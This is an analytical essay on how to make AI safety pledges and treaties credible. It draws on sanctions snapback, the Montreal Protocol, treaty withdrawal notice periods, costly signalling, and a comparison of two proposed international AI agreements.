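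Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their option to do so expired. Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60%, against the agreed limit of 3.67%. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the fifteen votes in the Security Council. Russia and China then tried to postpone the deadline by six months, but their resolution failed by the same margin and they had no other way to stop the process within the Council. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

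The snapback mechanism worked as its designers intended, but it did not prevent the breach. Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019, the year after the United States left and restored its own sanctions, and the Europeans waited six years to trigger the snapback. When Washington tried to trigger it in 2020, most of the Council replied that it had lost the right by leaving. Russia and China also rejected the 2025 result as legally void. An automatic penalty raises d, but a state still has to trigger it, and the sanctions are weaker if other states don't apply them.

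The EU made a similar change to its deficit rules in 2011. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it. When Portugal and Spain faced fines in 2016, the Commission itself recommended that they pay nothing. The change had made fines harder for ministers to block, but it had also moved the political pressure to the Commission.

AI work currently continues by default until someone stops it. A regulator could reverse this default by issuing permits for large training runs that lapse if an evaluator reports an unresolved danger, unless the regulator renews them. Amodei's waiting period only partly reverses it, because the period begins automatically but also ends automatically unless the agency extends it. A stricter rule would continue the wait until the agency ended it.

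The burden of proof is also a kind of default, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the disagreement among researchers over who should carry it. Because a good score on a test of dangerous knowledge proves little, Luca Righetti wants tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". When the evidence is inconclusive, Righetti's approach favours continuing development, while Miotti and Wasil's favours stopping. But Britain's AI Security Institute says that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict burden on developers might amount to a ban for now. One's view of how dangerous the next models will be determines whether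 that is a fault in the proposal or its purpose.

### Assurance that others will do the same

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that gave its members reason to trust one another. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. No country had to cut its use until countries making up most of the market were also bound. In the worked example, a condition like this rules out the worst row of the table, where the developer is bound and the rival was never going to stop. The Seoul commitments, signed by sixteen companies, had no such condition.

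Members of the protocol also agreed not to import the chemicals from countries that stayed out, and later extended this ban to some products that contained them. This kept countries outside the treaty from making money by supplying those inside it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argued that these trade measures made each country want to join once enough others had, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

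Trade measures help even a party that doubts its rival will stop, because they reduce what the rival gains by continuing. Suppose a developer would lose 30 if its rival overtook it, but only 10 if the rival were cut off from advanced chips. The cutoff then reduces the developer's total loss from stopping while the rival continues from 40 to 20. If the rival is equally likely to stop or continue, the penalty needed to make the developer stop falls from 21 to 11.

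AI is a harder case than ozone. Substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals arrived quickly, and some of the companies that made the old chemicals expected to sell the new ones, but there is no substitute for a more capable AI model. The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips now, so it cannot use those restrictions as a threat. It could offer to relax them for a country that joins an agreement and accepts inspection, but many American officials see them as the main protection of the US lead in AI.

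Compliance with an AI pledge is harder to check than compliance with the ozone treaty. That treaty relied mainly on countries' own reports, but outsiders could also measure banned chemicals in the atmosphere, a test that no government controlled. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to count chips and check what they are doing. They would also have to show that no unknown data centre exists, which is much harder than inspecting a known one.

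### Slow exits and slow amendments

A promise to pause for six months is not very credible if whoever made it can withdraw it in a day. A notice period keeps the old penalty in force for a while after they change their mind. If the developer in the worked example had to give six months' notice before loosening its pledge, it would serve the whole pause even if it announced the change when the threshold was reached. With 30 days' notice, it would serve one month. It would serve none of the pause under California's rule, which allows 30 days after a change to explain it.

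The Paris climate agreement shows how delay can limit a withdrawal. No country could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and leaving took another year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, and gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after he lost the election, and his successor rejoined in February 2021. The country was therefore outside the agreement for only 107 days. But the notice period did not stop the Trump administration from weakening American climate rules throughout its term.

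The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and, after talks with the United States, suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed only the one remaining day. The notice period allowed time for negotiation in 1993 but gave no protection in 2003.

AI developers have nothing comparable, though Anthropic has some internal safeguards. Williams and Freund list an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, an annual outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and a rule that most employees can read the unredacted risk reports. These safeguards give employees enough information to object, and their resignations would hurt the company.

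Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the policy. Giving the trustees a veto over any change that loosens a safeguard would require no sacrifice from Anthropic today and would make a later revision much harder. Trustees who share the leaders' view of the AI race might approve the change anyway, so it matters more that the trustees are independent than that they have a veto.

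### Costly signals and giving up the option

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use far superior AI to threaten their survival. This promise is even harder to keep than a pause, and it matters because a frightened rival might attack before the American lead became overwhelming. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would give one country such dominance, but they think other governments might fear that it would.

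There are several kinds of costly signal. A promiser pays a *sunk cost* immediately, whatever it does later. *Tying hands* means arranging to suffer later, usually through its reputation, if it breaks its word. It pays a *reducible cost* now and recovers it if it behaves. In the worked example, a developer that spends 10 on a gesture of goodwill has lost the 10 whether or not it stops, so continuing is still better by 2. If it puts the 10 in escrow, recoverable only if it stops, losing the 10 acts as a penalty for continuing. If its rival also stops, the developer now does better by 8 if it keeps its promise.

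A sunk cost could still help if only sincere countries would accept it, but Patell and Guest argue that when the prize is dominance, an aggressive country has even more to gain from appearing harmless while it builds its lead. Reputation may also fail, because other states punish a broken promise by refusing later cooperation, and a state that has outgrown all the others may not need that cooperation. Escrow does not depend on other states' disapproval, but the deposit would have to be enormous, and a sum that seems large today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

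They also point out that intentions change. A signal may prove that today's government is sincere, but not that the next one will be, or that the same officials will stay sincere once dominance is within reach. A company's intentions may likewise change under a new chief executive, or under the same one after a stock market listing.

The surest way to make a pledge hold is to make the forbidden action impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a war. With AI, a government could try to build systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when ordered to. Hardware that limits what chips can do might enforce this, but may take several years to develop. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably, and rivals would struggle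 to verify that they do. Even a harmless model might design a harmful technology or help build a successor without the same limits.

Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would convince a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. They are more optimistic about a realistic rival that is unsure of both, because several imperfect measures together might keep it from attacking. Similarly, in a pause, a rival that is already fairly confident needs less reassurance.

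Company pledges matter too. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The research found that Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese official who thinks this way will read promises from OpenAI or Anthropic as statements about what Washington will allow, and will discount them if Washington has promised nothing.

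### Two draft treaties

Few proposals for an AI treaty combine these features in detail. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would place training above a set amount of computation under strict oversight. An international network of government AI safety institutes would audit the model, the developer's security and its management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

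*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. The institute has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, and the paper proposes halting progress towards it, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers have already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as many operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

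| Feature | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Treaty duties on developers above a threshold | Treaty ban, with research restrictions |
| Who declares the threshold met | Safety institutes, after audits | Anyone who can count the computation |
| Default | Work continues unless the institutes pause it | Work stays banned unless the parties raise the limit |
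| Assurance | Audits of models, security and management | Chip tracking, inspections and independent checks by the United States and China |
| Changing the rules | A flexible structure that adapts to research | An Executive Council, at first only the two powers, can alter the limits |

The ban has the better design on credibility alone. Its condition is a number, so a party can hardly claim that the result is ambiguous, and continuing to comply requires no new decision. Scher and colleagues also take assurance more seriously, since they would require any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. They estimate that an American pause without China would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two powers alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught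 up. The agreement therefore has to become global, and they suggest building it in stages.

The main weakness of the agreement Scher and colleagues propose is its amendment rule. They keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can respond quickly, but this also means that two governments could together raise the limit whenever both found it inconvenient. A greater obstacle is that, as they acknowledge, the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The conditional treaty requires less of governments at signing, but its institutes would later have to order a pause over the objections of a powerful developer and its home government, using tests that cannot settle whether a model is safe. It is therefore more likely than the other agreement to be signed, but also more likely to fail when a pause is required.

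### Binding a promise to the wrong number

All of these devices make a pledge harder to escape, which is a drawback if the pledge is mistaken. The compute thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so at most one of them can be about right. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with less computation, so even a well-chosen limit becomes too loose with time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators should review such limits as often as every couple of months. Williams and Freund similarly do not want the industry to settle company frameworks prematurely.

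A limit that is too strict also harms people by delaying useful medicine and software, and it gives the parties a reason to abandon the agreement. Foreclosure is even riskier. Patell and Guest warn that technology able to lock good principles into AI systems could also lock in bad ones, and might prevent developers from correcting a model's goals after an accident.

The best approach is to fix the procedure for changing a threshold but not the threshold itself. Regulators could let developers tighten a limit immediately but require notice, published evidence and outside approval before they loosen one. Loosening should be harder because only a limit that is too strict can reliably be corrected later. Scher and colleagues start with low limits for the same reason.

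The rule must still allow loosening when the evidence supports it, or the parties will eventually leave. The approving body could apply the four questions about learning and temptation. It could leave news about rivals to the pledge's escape clause, which requires a developer to admit that it is lowering its safeguards.

Outside approval will be hard to get, because Lifland is probably right that contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports letting the government block dangerous models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. A smaller reform would avoid most of that difficulty. California already requires developers to publish and justify every material change to their safety rules within 30 days of making it. If they had to publish a loosened rule 30 days before it took effect,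 employees, evaluators and the attorney general could object while the old rule still applied.
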